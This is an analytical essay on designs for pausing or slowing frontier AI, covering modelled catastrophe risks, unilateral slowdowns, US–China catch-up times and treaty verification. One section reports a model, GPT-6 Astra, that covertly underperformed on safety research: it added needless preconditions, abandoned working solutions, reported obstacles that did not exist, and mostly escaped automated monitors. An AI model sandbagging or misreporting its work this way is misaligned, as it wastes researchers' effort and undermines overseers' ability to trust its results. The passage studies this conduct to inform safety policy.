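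This plan depends heavily on whether early lessons still apply to later models. If half of the lab's safety knowledge becomes useless as capability rises through the takeoff period, research would have to be slightly more productive than Gan inferred. Research from before the transformer suggests such losses are possible, and a change in how models reason could cause them again.

### Whether AI can do the hard parts

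Many people who favour a speed limit or a late pause think that time near the frontier is the most valuable. They would keep developing until AI can do much of the safety research, then spend most of the available time at that level. A natural stopping point is when AI could automate both AI research and the remaining safety work. Stronger models might not help much beyond that point if people still had to check the results, because the work could go only as fast as researchers could understand it. On this view, developers should stop earlier if they can no longer be confident of controlling the models.

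Supporters of a full halt reply that AI able to do the hard parts of alignment would already be too dangerous to trust. Researchers can test software by running it, but they have no comparable test for whether a training method will still work on an AI smarter than they are. A model might give them a convincing but wrong answer, by mistake or on purpose, and they would have to rely on its judgment where an error would matter most.

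The two sides disagree about whether AI will become useful for alignment research before people lose control of it. If it does, developers could stop in the gap between those two points and get a great deal of research done, but otherwise waiting for stronger models only brings the danger closer. The supporters of *AI 2040* who argue for using AI labour are not certain that the gap exists, and some would fall back on raising human intelligence if it proved too small.

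Some supporters of a halt want to use the time mainly to raise human intelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think even today's best scientists are not clever enough to solve alignment and want more capable people to attempt it. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, expects any method based on biology to take more than a decade. Scientists would have to develop the method and create the enhanced people, who would then do the research at the speed of a biological brain. A copy of a human brain running on a computer could work much faster, but Carlsmith thinks that technology is far away and cites an estimate that fewer than 500 people work on it directly. AI could speed up their work, but then this plan would also rely on AI labour.

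Some supporters of a halt see less difference between the plans, because governments could stop now and still choose a slow, careful advance later, once researchers had good evidence that it was safe. A defender of the gradual approach objected that the treaty would substantially slow ordinary safety research in the meantime, and that the political situation could get worse over 30 years. Exempting more safety research from the treaty could partly meet the first objection, at the risk of letting some capability research through.

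Gan's model offers a rough test of when to pause. In it, a lab pauses for 12 months, moves its research compute to safety, and then follows the rest of its normal timetable. Pausing later could help because safety research may work better on stronger models and the results have less time to become outdated.

| Productivity of safety research on the final model, compared with the first | Knowledge that survives the takeoff period | Best month to start | Chance of catastrophe, starting at once | Chance of catastrophe, best start |
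|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Three times | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Same | Half | 2.1 | 31% | 31% |
| Three times | Half | 9.2 | 30% | 27% |

Waiting is worthwhile only when both advantages are present, and even then it lowers the chance of catastrophe by only three percentage points, because development before the pause is also dangerous. By Gan's equations, a lab at full speed has run a 10% risk of catastrophe by month 10 and a 29% risk by month 15, when it reaches the halfway point of capability, and nothing it learns later can undo that risk.

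These numbers weaken the case for waiting until the last moment, but they do not settle when to pause. All four cases start at the Automated Coder, so they do not cover stopping at today's level. A threefold gain in productivity is also much smaller than supporters of AI labour expect. Waiting would look much better if stronger models made safety research 50 times faster and early lessons mostly became outdated. But if those models also misled the researchers, productivity might fall as capability rose, and the best time to pause would be earlier.

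### The model that did worse on safety research

In November 2026, OpenAI reported evidence that its model GPT-6 Astra was quietly doing worse work on safety research than on other research. OpenAI's staff first noticed this on August 20, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*. Astra kept adding unnecessary preconditions to safety tasks, dropped solutions that worked and reported obstacles that did not exist. One researcher using it to study sabotage by AI models made no progress for days, then advanced quickly after switching to another model.

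To test the suspicion, OpenAI built pairs of coding tasks that differed only in their names, comments and documentation, which made one version look like safety research and the other like capability research. Astra completed 10% of the items on a hidden marking scheme in the safety version and 16% in the capability version. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed almost no difference between the two versions.

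OpenAI then removed groups of attempts to see what explained the gap of six points:

| Attempts left in the comparison | Gap in points |
|---|---|
| All | 6 |
| Without open refusals | 5 |
| Also without those where Astra's written reasoning showed a plan to hide its lack of help | 4.7 |
| Also without those where the reasoning showed any ethical doubt, however brief | 0.75 |

Most of the gap therefore came from attempts in which Astra expressed some doubt about the task but did not refuse it or record a decision to hold back. This makes the problem hard to monitor. thezvi's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* reports that OpenAI's automatic monitors did not flag the behaviour as misalignment in most of the sessions where staff had noticed it.

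The behaviour also appeared in everyday use. Astra's reasoning contained a clear decision to help less without telling the user in 0.25% of safety-related requests from OpenAI's employees, compared with 0.11% of requests about ordinary capability research. These figures probably miss many cases, because Astra's reasoning showed no such decision for most of the gap in the coding test.

Soares took the finding as a sign that developers do not understand what happens inside their models and should back off. Marcus Williams of OpenAI gave a simpler explanation, that Astra treated some of the tasks as suspicious but avoided refusing openly. Some of them did look suspicious, such as training a model to evade monitoring. This explanation fits the data well, because the gap grew by half when Astra was told to be careful. OpenAI found no sign that Astra was strategically obstructing safety research,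 but it could not rule out motives that never appeared in the written reasoning.

The cause matters less to a researcher relying on the results. The researcher loses some time if a model openly refuses a task, but may abandon a good method if the model reports that it failed. Checking every important result with a second model would help, but it would take compute and staff time away from new research.

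The learn-first plan has little room for error. If all safety research lost as much as Astra's did in the test, its productivity would fall to about 63% of Gan's figure, too low to keep the plan below its ceiling. This is only an illustration, because a coding score does not measure how much research reduces danger. But it suggests that a company should not assume AI speeds up safety research as much as capability research.

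Both sides of the dispute can use the finding. Supporters of a halt can point out that a model too weak to solve alignment was already unreliable at helping with it. Supporters of AI labour can answer that people discovered the problem with ordinary tests while it was still fairly harmless, and that other models did the work. In one experiment, OpenAI removed the gap by subtracting the changes that one set of training data had made to Astra's weights. But it could not show that the data had caused the behaviour, so nobody yet knows how to prevent it in the next model.

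### How long a delay is worth having

Carlsmith supports restraint, but he does not accept that using AI labour for safety research is hopeless. He argues that this research takes time even when AI does most of it. If developers need more time than a race allows, and nobody is willing to slow down, humanity loses control. Anyone who accepts that this could happen needs a plan for it.

Carlsmith also weighs the harm of waiting. People die every year from causes that a safe superintelligence might prevent, and civilisation faces other threats, such as engineered pandemics and nuclear war. Carlsmith uses an average death rate of 0.75% a year and a 0.1% yearly chance of an existential catastrophe unrelated to AI. If safe superintelligence would remove both risks, another year of delay is worthwhile as long as it lowers the risk from AI by more than the risk people face while waiting. The reduction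 must be somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point, depending on how much weight one gives to people alive today.

We can combine this test with Gan's inferred productivity. In the table, we start from a 75% risk and assume that each year of research removes 64% of the remaining risk. We leave out the small risk from existing models during the wait.

| Years of delay | Remaining chance of catastrophe | Reduction in the last year, in points |
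|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39% | 36 |
| 2 | 16% | 23 |
| 3 | 6% | 10 |
| 4 | 2.2% | 3.9 |
| 5 | 0.8% | 1.4 |
| 6 | 0.3% | 0.5 |
| 7 | 0.1% | 0.2 |
| 8 | 0.04% | 0.06 |

Someone who counts only the deaths of people alive today would stop after five years, because the sixth year lowers the risk by less than 0.75 percentage points. With the 2.5% death rate that Bostrom uses in a similar analysis, they would stop after four. Someone who cares only about the survival of civilisation would stop after seven. Bostrom concludes that people who consider only their own generation should accept a delay of a few years at most, but Carlsmith thinks it would be a serious moral mistake to ignore future people.

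Less productive research would justify a longer delay, up to a point. If research were half as productive and the starting risk were still 75%, the first year would lower the risk by only 19 percentage points, but delay would remain worthwhile for nine years by the first standard and 13 by the second. If research produced nothing, no delay would be worthwhile.

Later years would probably achieve less than earlier ones, because researchers solve the easiest problems first. Carlsmith therefore expects the first few years to be the most valuable and is skeptical of delays of several decades. For the same reason, Carlsmith warns against requiring something like a mathematical proof of safety before development resumes. Once the risk from AI is falling very slowly, waiting for certainty could do more harm than it prevents, which is a problem for full halts that end only when safety is beyond doubt.

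Carlsmith envisions something closer to a series of threshold pauses than to one long halt. Developers would have to meet a safety standard before each new stage, and they would continue alignment research, much of it with AI, while they tried to meet it. Carlsmith rejects the view that people worried about AI should give up technical safety work and campaign only for a ban. Even a successful ban might not last, and researchers would then need whatever they had learned.

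### Research without new models

Some opponents argue that a pause would deprive alignment research of feedback. Researchers learn by trying a method on a model and seeing where it fails. Without new models, they may spend years solving problems that more capable AI does not have and overlook the problems it does have.

Astra's weakness at safety research, for example, was almost absent in GPT-5.6 Sol. It developed during Astra's reinforcement learning, when the gap between the two kinds of task rose from nearly zero to six points. Researchers who had only Sol to study could not have found it. Under Scher and colleagues' treaty, they would also have trouble reproducing a problem that appears only in large-scale training, because the treaty bans further training of an existing model beyond 10²³ operations.

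However, researchers today are not limited by a lack of new failures. OpenAI was still looking for the cause of Astra's behaviour when it published its report, and researchers cannot yet explain much of what older models do. They could probably make good use of a year or two with existing models. The objection becomes stronger as a halt goes on, because researchers gradually run out of problems they can study in today's models.

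Feedback is also less useful for the failures that people fear most. If a model behaved well until it was strong enough to take over, researchers would see nothing unusual beforehand and might get no second chance. Studying stronger models would then help only if researchers could examine the models' goals directly or provoke the bad behaviour under safe conditions.

A speed limit seems to suit this kind of learning, since people can study each model before the next one arrives, provided the intervals are long enough. When OpenAI published its report, 76 days after staff first noticed the problem, it still did not know the cause. Amodei has proposed that a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build its successor. That wait would have been over, or nearly over, when the report came out.

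## How long one company or country can slow down alone

Amodei called Anthropic's six-week delay "very substantial", though it is much shorter than the 12-month pauses in Gan's calculations. According to Freedom Bunker, his reason was that the leading American companies are usually only a few months apart and seldom lead Chinese models by more than six to 12 months. Without an agreement, a company or country that slows down uses up some of its lead.

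### What a company loses by slowing alone

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* reports that Anthropic warned in its share prospectus that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" and reduce revenue. The company had already held back its model Mythos from February to June 2026, and Amodei later wrote that it probably lost much of a several-month lead as a result. Google released four frontier models between mid-October and November 18. Competition was also one reason Anthropic gave up its promise to pause.

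A lone pause can also put a less careful company in the lead. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* compares the AI industry to Boeing, which hid the limitations of its 737 Max while trying to catch up with Airbus. If the most cautious AI company stops, a rival under similar pressure may be the first to build the most dangerous models.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three equal labs that compete for commercial leadership during the takeoff period. Each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by about 1.08. If a lab falls a year behind both rivals, its chance of winning drops from 33% to 17%. If it falls six weeks behind, its chance drops to 31%. Amodei evidently thinks a six-week delay would hurt a lab's chances more than this.

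A lab in the model accepts another month of delay only if the delay removes enough danger. For a lab acting alone, the minimum is

N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

- N is the number of labs, here three.
- r is the monthly rate at which a lab discounts later income, 0.25%.
- κ measures how much an earlier arrival improves a lab's odds, 0.075 per month.
- π is the commercial prize as a share of everything the labs stand to gain, one half.

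The first term is N × r because a lab that slows alone reduces only its own third of the danger but bears the full loss from waiting. The total is about 8.3% a month. If one rule bound all three labs, they would accept any month of delay that removed more than 0.25% of the danger, because none of them would fall behind the others.

In the next table, all three labs start with half their compute in capability research, which carries a 75% risk of catastrophe. One lab then cuts its share, and the others respond.

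| Research share of the lab that slows | Rivals' research share | Risk if it slows alone | Risk if all three make the same cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |

Even a lab that almost stops achieves only 27% of what the same rule would achieve if it applied to the whole industry. Its rivals slow down a little because they have one fewer serious competitor. If the prize were smaller, a modest cut by one lab would make the others speed up.

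This does not prove that competition for the prize causes the race, because Gan chose the value of κ that makes three labs use exactly half their compute for research. The prize also matters less if AI is less dangerous. With a 25% risk at full speed, the prize explains on average less than half the difference in risk between racing and a common rule.

### What stands in the way of acting together

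Companies could protect their positions by slowing down together, but American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. In his September essay, Amodei asked the government for a narrow waiver that would let rival labs discuss joint limits on the pace of development (Miller, 2026, *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*).

Six days after the essay appeared, four subscribers to AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports their claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, which would make subscriptions less valuable. Their main evidence is that Altman, Musk and Hassabis all publicly supported Amodei's proposals the day he published them. They also cite the "Pacing the Frontier" letter. The plaintiffs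 do not object to a company slowing down by itself. They will have to show that public statements of support amounted to an agreement, but even a weak case may make executives more careful about what they discuss.

Altman replied to Amodei that companies do not need to wait for an exemption or a new law before they start work on safety. That is true of anything a company can do alone, such as admitting outside evaluators. Shared safety standards are probably less legally risky than a shared speed limit, since the plaintiffs complain that progress would be slower than under competition. Gan notes that under US Department of Justice guidance, courts weigh the benefits of some joint research and standard-setting against the harm to competition, instead of treating it as automatically illegal. It is uncertain whether a joint limit on research would qualify for this treatment.

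Most antitrust experts consulted by the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, for *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) opposed a formal exemption from antitrust law but welcomed guidance from regulators. Regulators could tell companies which conversations are safe, and courts could still punish an agreement that mainly protects profits.

Smaller competitors fear such an agreement. AP's *The problem with slowing down AI* reports that Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected that a few powerful labs from one country would set the rules "behind an antitrust waiver". The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that the regulations Amodei wants would also hurt new companies, which could not afford to comply. It quotes his view that regulating every US frontier company is the most effective method because it covers those unwilling to cooperate. A law would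 also largely avoid the antitrust problem, since companies could obey it without making agreements with each other.

The White House accord of September 2026 does not fill this gap, because it sets no penalties and no limit on speed. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip company Nvidia promised internal controls, a team to check them, outside audits and oversight by an independent board committee. In Gan's model, if every lab raises safety research from 5% to 25% of its compute but remains free to choose its speed, the labs increase capability research from 50% to 75% of their compute, because going fast has become less dangerous. The risk falls only to 54%, compared with 4% if a common rule also sets their speed. The model exaggerates the labs' response, because real labs need income and would not take all their compute away from customers, but it shows how competition can offset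 part of the benefit of better safety work.

### Why catching up takes longer than the lead

If the US government required all American companies to slow down, they could do so without losing ground to each other, and the main worry would be China. China is behind partly because it does less research of its own, and it advances partly by learning from American models and methods. Once the United States stopped, China would have less and less left to learn from it, so China's progress would slow as it approached the American level.

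Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, gives a formula for how long a follower needs to reach a leader that has halted:

T* = ln(1 + u) / δ, where u = δ × G₀ / a

- T* is the catch-up time in months.
- G₀ is the gap in capability when the leader halts.
- δ is the fraction of the remaining gap that the follower closes each month by learning from the leader.
- a is the follower's speed from its own research, in capability gained per month.
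- u compares the two sources of progress at the moment of the halt. If u is 4, the follower gets four times as much from the leader as from its own research.

The raw lead is the time the follower would need to close the gap at its present speed, G₀ / (a + δG₀). Suppose this is six months, and each month the follower closes 13.3% of the remaining gap by learning from the leader (δ) and another 3.4% of the original gap through its own research (a). In the first six months after the leader halts, the follower closes 69% of the gap. The remaining 31% takes another six months because the follower has less to copy as the gap shrinks. Catching up therefore takes 12 months, twice the raw lead.

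The AI Futures Project has made a similar estimate for the real race. It puts the American lead at about four to eight months and thinks China would need approximately a year to catch up if the United States halted. The group does not claim to have measured either number. With the formula, one can work out how dependent on the United States China would have to be for both to be true:

| Raw lead | Share of China's progress that must come from learning, for a 12-month catch-up time |
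|---|---|
| 4 months | 94% |
| 6 months | 80% |
| 8 months | 58% |

If the lead is at the low end of the group's range, a year is plausible only if China is making almost no progress on its own. A year is easier to believe if the lead is closer to eight months.

A leading company can slow down for much less time than a leading country, because its domestic rivals have similar amounts of compute and do most of their own research. A follower with as much compute as the leader and a six-month lag catches up in 4.4 months rather than six, because compute has grown since the leader did the same work. By the same calculation, a three-month lead over a rival with equal compute lasts about two and a half months.

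### How large the lead is now

Recent estimates of the gap differ by a factor of about four. The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best Chinese model with downloadable weights, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. In October, Epoch AI put open-weight models six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. Amodei's range goes up to 12 months.

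Some of the disagreement comes from what people measure. Raschka compared released models, but the leading American companies have stronger unreleased ones, so the true gap is probably wider than three months. Chinese companies may also have unreleased models. Benchmark scores can understate the gap if a follower has copied the leader's answers without matching the leader's ability to do new research.

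The next table applies Gan's formula to the range of estimates. It gives the catch-up time in months.

| Raw lead | No learning from the leader | Half of progress from learning | 80% of progress from learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3 | 4.2 | 6 |
| 6 months | 6 | 8.3 | 12 |
| 12 months | 12 | 17 | 24 |

If a government planned a 12-month halt, China could therefore catch up after three months or still be a year behind when the halt ended.

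Compute offers another check on the estimate. In Gan's main scenario, the follower's own research is only 13% as fast as the leader's would be at the same level of capability. Because research speed rises with the square root of compute, that corresponds to 1.7% of the leader's compute. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimated in November 2025 that the United States had about ten times as much compute as China. At that ratio, if China used the same share of its compute for research, its own research would be 32% as fast. In Gan's variants with followers about this fast, catching up takes 7.6 to 9.1 months. A year is therefore an optimistic estimate unless the American advantage in compute has grown considerably.

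### Halting, slowing or waiting while a rival races

A unilateral halt has a fixed limit, which is 12 months in the main scenario. If the leader stops for that long, it restarts just as the follower catches up. The leader then pulls ahead again, because the follower has nothing left to learn from the leader and its own research is slow.

A leader that keeps moving can take longer. Suppose it advances at a steady speed ν. The gap then moves towards

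(ν − a) / δ

If ν is larger than a, this is positive and the follower never catches up. If ν is smaller, the follower eventually overtakes the leader, unless the leader finishes the takeoff period first. The leader only needs to match the follower's own research, because the follower can't learn from a leader it has already reached.

To avoid being overtaken before it finishes, the leader must put roughly as much compute into capability research as the follower's own research is worth. In the main scenario, that is 1.7% of the leader's usual research compute, or about 0.85% of all its compute. At this share, the takeoff period lasts 47 months instead of 18, and the follower catches up just as the leader finishes. At 0.5%, with a quarter of compute going to safety, the follower overtakes the leader after about 20 months.

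The minimum would be higher against a stronger rival. If China had a tenth of American compute and used half of it for research, the United States would have to use about 5% of its own to match that. The AI Futures Project's minimum shares would leave only that much for capability research.

A rule can keep the leader ahead and still be unsafe, because the follower's models are dangerous too. In the next table, the follower races throughout and learns about safety half as fast as the leader does at full speed. The second and third columns assume that danger from both countries ends when the first one reaches top-expert-dominating AI. The last column assumes that the danger continues until both reach it.

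| Leader's rule | Global risk of catastrophe | Part that comes from the follower | Shortest catch-up time | Global risk if both must finish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12-month pause, research compute moved to safety | 29% | 10% | 0 months | 94% |
| 5% of compute for capability, 25% for safety | 41% | 31% | 4.5 months | 86% |
| 25% for safety, taken from customers, no delay | 57% | 16% | 9.9 months | 99% |
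| 0.85% for capability, 25% for safety | 67% | 64% | 0 months | 67% |
| 12-month pause, all compute serving customers | 71% | 18% | 0 months | 96% |
| Full speed | 80% | 13% | 9.9 months | 99% |
| Lag on the models used for research | 87% | 36% | 3.9 months | 97% |
| Monthly risk ceiling | 97% | 47% | 1.5 months | 99% |

When only the leader follows them, the risk ceiling and the research-model lag are worse than no rule. If the leader had no rival, they would lower its risk from 75% to 65% and 68% respectively. But both rules slow the leader mainly near the end of the takeoff period, when each month is most dangerous. This gives the follower time to nearly catch up, so the world has two sets of very capable models, and no rule restrains the follower's.

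Fixed compute shares spread the delay over the whole takeoff period, and much of it comes while both countries' models are still fairly weak. The AI Futures Project considers this timing a defect when every country follows the same rule, but it is an advantage when a rival is racing. Regulators can still set the share too low, since at 0.85% almost all the danger comes from the country that is behind.

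The assumptions behind these results disadvantage the two worst-performing rules, the lag and the risk ceiling. The model uses the 21-month lag from Gan's earlier comparison, and it doesn't let a company use safer training methods under either rule. The AI Futures Project proposes a nine-month lag, which would add fewer dangerous months. The project would also loosen the risk ceiling if China sped up, but the model keeps it fixed.

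A leader that waits for a danger threshold before pausing loses some of the time it could pause for, but not much. As long as it goes at full speed, its catch-up time never falls below 9.9 months, so it could still stop for almost that long. Whether waiting is wise depends on how long the takeoff lasts. The best time for a lone pause is the start of an 18-month takeoff, but month 14.8 of a 36-month one. Pausing then gives a global risk of 49%, compared with 87% in a race.

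The last column shows a serious problem for every unilateral plan. If the first country to finish cannot protect the world from the other's models, a year's pause lowers the risk only from 99% to 94%. The slowest leader does best in this case because it gives the follower less to learn from, which leaves the follower more time to work on safety before its models become dangerous. Sharing safety research would help much more. If the follower's safety research remained slower than the leader's but the follower adopted half of the leader's safety progress, the risk after a year's pause would be 47%. If the follower's safety research were instead as productive as the leader's, the risk would be 62%.

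### Whether slowing down helps China

Opponents of a slowdown argue that the United States must not give China any time to catch up. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said "nothing else would matter" if China took the lead. On this view, even a small chance of losing the lead outweighs whatever safety researchers might learn during a slowdown.

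One reply is that an American slowdown would slow China too. Chinese companies improve their models partly by distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one, and partly by adopting American methods. If American companies advanced more slowly, Chinese companies would have less to copy. This reply is weakest for the first few months of a halt, when Chinese companies could keep learning from existing models, and for any Chinese company that can make large advances by itself. Zvi doubts that China would push the frontier much further after reaching it, and thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei believes.

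The risk of theft is another reason to question whether speed protects the lead. The AI Futures Project points out that American companies are far from being able to keep out a determined state. If they race to superhuman AI with their present security, China may have the same models almost immediately. If they slow down and use the time to improve security, they may have a larger lead when it matters most, even if China catches up somewhat first. This works only if security improves faster than the lead shrinks. A company that slowed down without improving its security would have a smaller lead and still be vulnerable to theft.

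Gan calculates that halving the rate at which the follower learns from the leader would lengthen the longest safe pause from 12 months to about 15. If the leader used the extra time for safety research, the global risk would fall from 29% to 18%. Slowing the follower's own research by a quarter, for example by restricting its chips, would add a month and a half and lower the risk to 24%. Small cuts in either rate have about the same effect, with a 10% cut adding roughly 0.6 months. Gan does not estimate the measures' cost or feasibility.

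The AI Futures Project also argues that a slowdown is reversible, because the United States could speed up again if China were about to take the lead. The government would need good intelligence about China's unreleased models to know when China was that close. By then the United States would have almost no lead, and so the least freedom to slow down again if a model turned out to be dangerous.

Restricting China's chips may gain time without making China more willing to slow down. The New Indian Express describes a two-player race model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. In one outcome, the leader pauses while the follower sprints to take advantage. The follower stops sprinting when it believes that losing control of AI would do it great harm, and cutting its chip supply does not have the same effect. The newspaper's columnist therefore criticises Amodei's September essay for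 spending three paragraphs on chips and one sentence on sharing information about AI incidents with Beijing.

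## How each design holds up when a party to an agreement cheats or leaves

A country that slows down under an agreement does not have to use up its lead, because its rivals slow down too, but it depends on inspectors to detect cheating. The other parties have to discover a violation and respond before the cheater gains an advantage they cannot reverse.

Rival governments have checked each other's compliance with an arms agreement without having to trust each other. *If you can't trust then verify* recounts how, for two decades, American inspectors waited outside a Russian missile factory and x-rayed any container big enough to hold a banned missile, while Russian inspectors checked what left an American factory in Utah.

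But inspections rarely remove all doubt. *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) describes the early 1963 talks on banning all nuclear tests. On-site inspections were needed because instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake. The Soviet Union offered three a year and the United States wanted seven. Neither number came from technical experts; each reflected a government's political judgment about how much doubt it could accept. The talks failed, and the treaty signed later that year left underground tests legal. Governments negotiating over AI would also have to decide how much doubt to accept, and the amount they face would depend partly on which design they choose.

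### What inspectors would have to establish

Under a full halt, inspectors must establish that nobody is carrying out large training runs or banned research. The training runs are easier to check for because they need big clusters of chips. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) adds that governments can restrict access to chips far more easily than to data or algorithms. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), inspectors could begin counting chips and installing cameras in data centres immediately if the host country let them in.

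They would also need to know what the chips are doing. *Article VII* of Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, on the website If Anyone Builds It, would let them measure power use, heat and network traffic. They could rerun some of the declared work on their own computers to check whether the results match.

A speed limit permits some frontier research, so inspectors can't prove a breach just by finding such research. They must find out how a company divides its compute, or how capable its unreleased models are. In an agreement between countries, this could mean showing a rival's inspectors some of a company's most valuable secrets. *The Closing Window* argues that governments need largely the same monitoring to slow AI development as to halt it.

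Under a threshold pause, inspectors need test results from inside companies. They must also confirm that each company tested its best model and that the model showed its full ability. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* adds that such tests miss dangers nobody has thought of. It recommends using compute to trigger a pause and capability tests mainly to decide when the compute limit has become too high.

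| Design | What inspectors must establish | How plainly a breach shows |
|---|---|---|
| Full halt | No large training runs, no large hidden clusters, no banned research | Plainly for a large training run, poorly for small experiments |
| Speed limit | How companies divide their compute, or how capable their unreleased models are | Often unclear, because permitted and forbidden work look alike |
| Threshold pause | Honest results for every company's best model | Poorly, unless inspectors run the tests themselves |

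Under a threshold pause, governments may also see little reason to admit foreign inspectors before any model reaches the threshold, because nobody has to stop until then. But if the inspectors aren't in place by that point, they will learn of the dangerous model too late.

### Checking for banned research

Counting chips reveals little about small experiments, so governments that halt AI would need other ways to check research. Scher lists 28: eight for finding secret projects, 12 for checking organisations that have declared themselves to inspectors, five for checking what declared chips are doing, and three for keeping dangerous models and methods from spreading.

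Known companies would be the easiest to watch. Auditors could work inside them full time, as US government inspectors have done at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. Several employees from different divisions could regularly sign statements that they know of no banned research. An AI model could read all of a company's code and report only apparent violations, which would protect trade secrets. However, each country would want proof that the review took place and that nobody had tricked the model. The model might also sabotage the review, and Astra's weak performance on safety research makes that somewhat more plausible.

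A secret government project is harder to find, and Scher puts whistleblowers first among the ways to look for one. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices financial markets, pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010. Someone who exposed a government's AI project would need more than money, so Scher suggests offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families.

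Inspectors could also demand to see a suspicious site at short notice. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention can already demand an inspection of any facility in another member country, and the host may not refuse. No member has ever done so, which suggests that governments hesitate to accuse each other formally, though the right may still discourage cheating.

Interviews with researchers will reveal less as AI takes over their work. Some of the 28 methods are not ready to use, and others may prove undesirable. The list includes polygraphs, even though scientists have not shown that they are reliable, because a weak signal might still justify a closer look.

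### How much a cheat gains before discovery

The table compares what would happen under each design if a breach went unnoticed for six months. It uses Gan's assumption that research speed rises with the square root of compute. The last column gives the extra progress, measured in the time it would take at full speed.

| Design | Example of a breach | Extra progress in six months |
|---|---|---|
| Full halt | A hidden project uses 0.5% of the compute that a leading company would normally use for research | 13 days |
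| Speed limit | A company that may use 5% of its compute for capability research uses 10% | 24 days |
| Threshold pause | A company conceals a positive test and continues at full speed | 6 months |

These examples are not equally likely, and embedded inspectors would probably notice the last one sooner. But they show why a full halt limits the damage from a single breach. A party that breaks a halt has to work with the chips it has hidden, whereas a company under a threshold pause already has a frontier model, a complete research team and all its data centres.

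If one party breaks a speed limit, the others can speed up quickly once they discover the breach, because their research teams are still working. After a long halt, they would have to rebuild their teams, and the cheat would get further ahead in the meantime.

Leaving an agreement openly raises similar problems. A government determined to race might ignore the withdrawal rules in Scher and colleagues' treaty, but it would still have to reassemble its researchers and get its chips out of monitored facilities. A country that left a speed limit or a threshold pause could race from the first day.

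### Why a higher threshold leaves less time

The closer the permitted models are to the danger level, the less progress a cheater still has to make, and the last part of that progress is also the fastest. The next table uses Gan's equation for the takeoff period to show how many months a country that secretly returned to full speed would need to reach top-expert-dominating AI.

| When the country starts to cheat | Agreement paused at the Automated Coder | Agreement paused halfway to top-expert-dominating AI |
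|---|---|---|
| At once | 18 | 2.9 |
| After one year | 11.2 | 1.5 |
| After two years | 6.5 | 0.8 |

A small hidden project would be much slower. If it had a constant 1% of the compute that a leading company uses for research at the start of the takeoff period, it would need about 26 years starting from the Automated Coder but only six starting from the halfway point. Pausing at the higher threshold would therefore leave about three-quarters less time.

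A proposal from September 2026 borrows its approach to cheating from the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which aimed to keep the country at least a year away from a bomb. Governments would choose how much time they need to detect and stop cheating, then work backwards to the most capable model they can permit. The proposal recommends two to three years, so that they would still have at least one year if the estimate were badly wrong. If someone published a better training method, governments would lower the limit.

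The proposal's author thinks AI is only one or two years from improving itself without human help, so even today's best models may leave too little time to respond. The proposal would therefore have companies destroy the weights of their strongest models, including GPT-6. Alignment researchers would then lose the models that supporters of a late pause most want them to study. A pause at the top-expert level, as in *AI 2040*, would keep such models for research but require much faster detection.

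### Losses that governments cannot reverse

Governments also could not prove to their rivals that they had destroyed every copy of a model's weights. The weights of the largest openly available models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. In *The Closing Window*, Peter Barnett of MIRI gives this as another reason to stop before anyone trains a dangerous model. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a cluster of only a few chips can run it.

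Barnett describes 15 ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI and rates how hard each would be to reverse. Five are almost impossible to reverse: continued progress in algorithms, a new and more efficient approach to AI, the development of a catastrophically dangerous model, the release of such a model, and the release of models that act on their own. Six are difficult to reverse, including the spread of untracked chips and society's growing dependence on AI. The other four, including a country's refusal to admit inspectors and the political influence of AI companies, are reversible.

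These ratings are one researcher's judgments, but they matter when choosing a design. A party that breaks a halt by building an unauthorised data centre can still shut it down, but if it breaks a threshold pause by training a dangerous model, nobody can undo that, even if the party confesses immediately and cooperates fully.

Barnett doubts that anyone will recognise the point of no return when it comes. Governments that have not decided whether to slow AI can still keep the option open by acting while most computing power is in a few large data centres and a handful of factories make nearly all the advanced chips. Waiting also creates a risk that countries expecting a ban will hoard chips before it takes effect.

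### When two rivals would keep an agreement

Gan models the decisions of two rival countries considering a joint pause at the start of the takeoff period. Both would stop capability research but continue safety research. In Gan's main scenario, if both countries comply, the pause lowers the risk of catastrophe from 80% to 27% if it lasts one year, 7% if it lasts two and 2.3% if it lasts three. But if the danger lasts until both countries reach top-expert-dominating AI, the risk after a two-year pause is still 79%.

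Either country could secretly resume development. The next table shows what a country gets in each case, before it pays for monitoring.

| | Its rival pauses | Its rival advances |
|---|---|---|
| The country pauses | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| The country advances | 3.2 | 1.0 |

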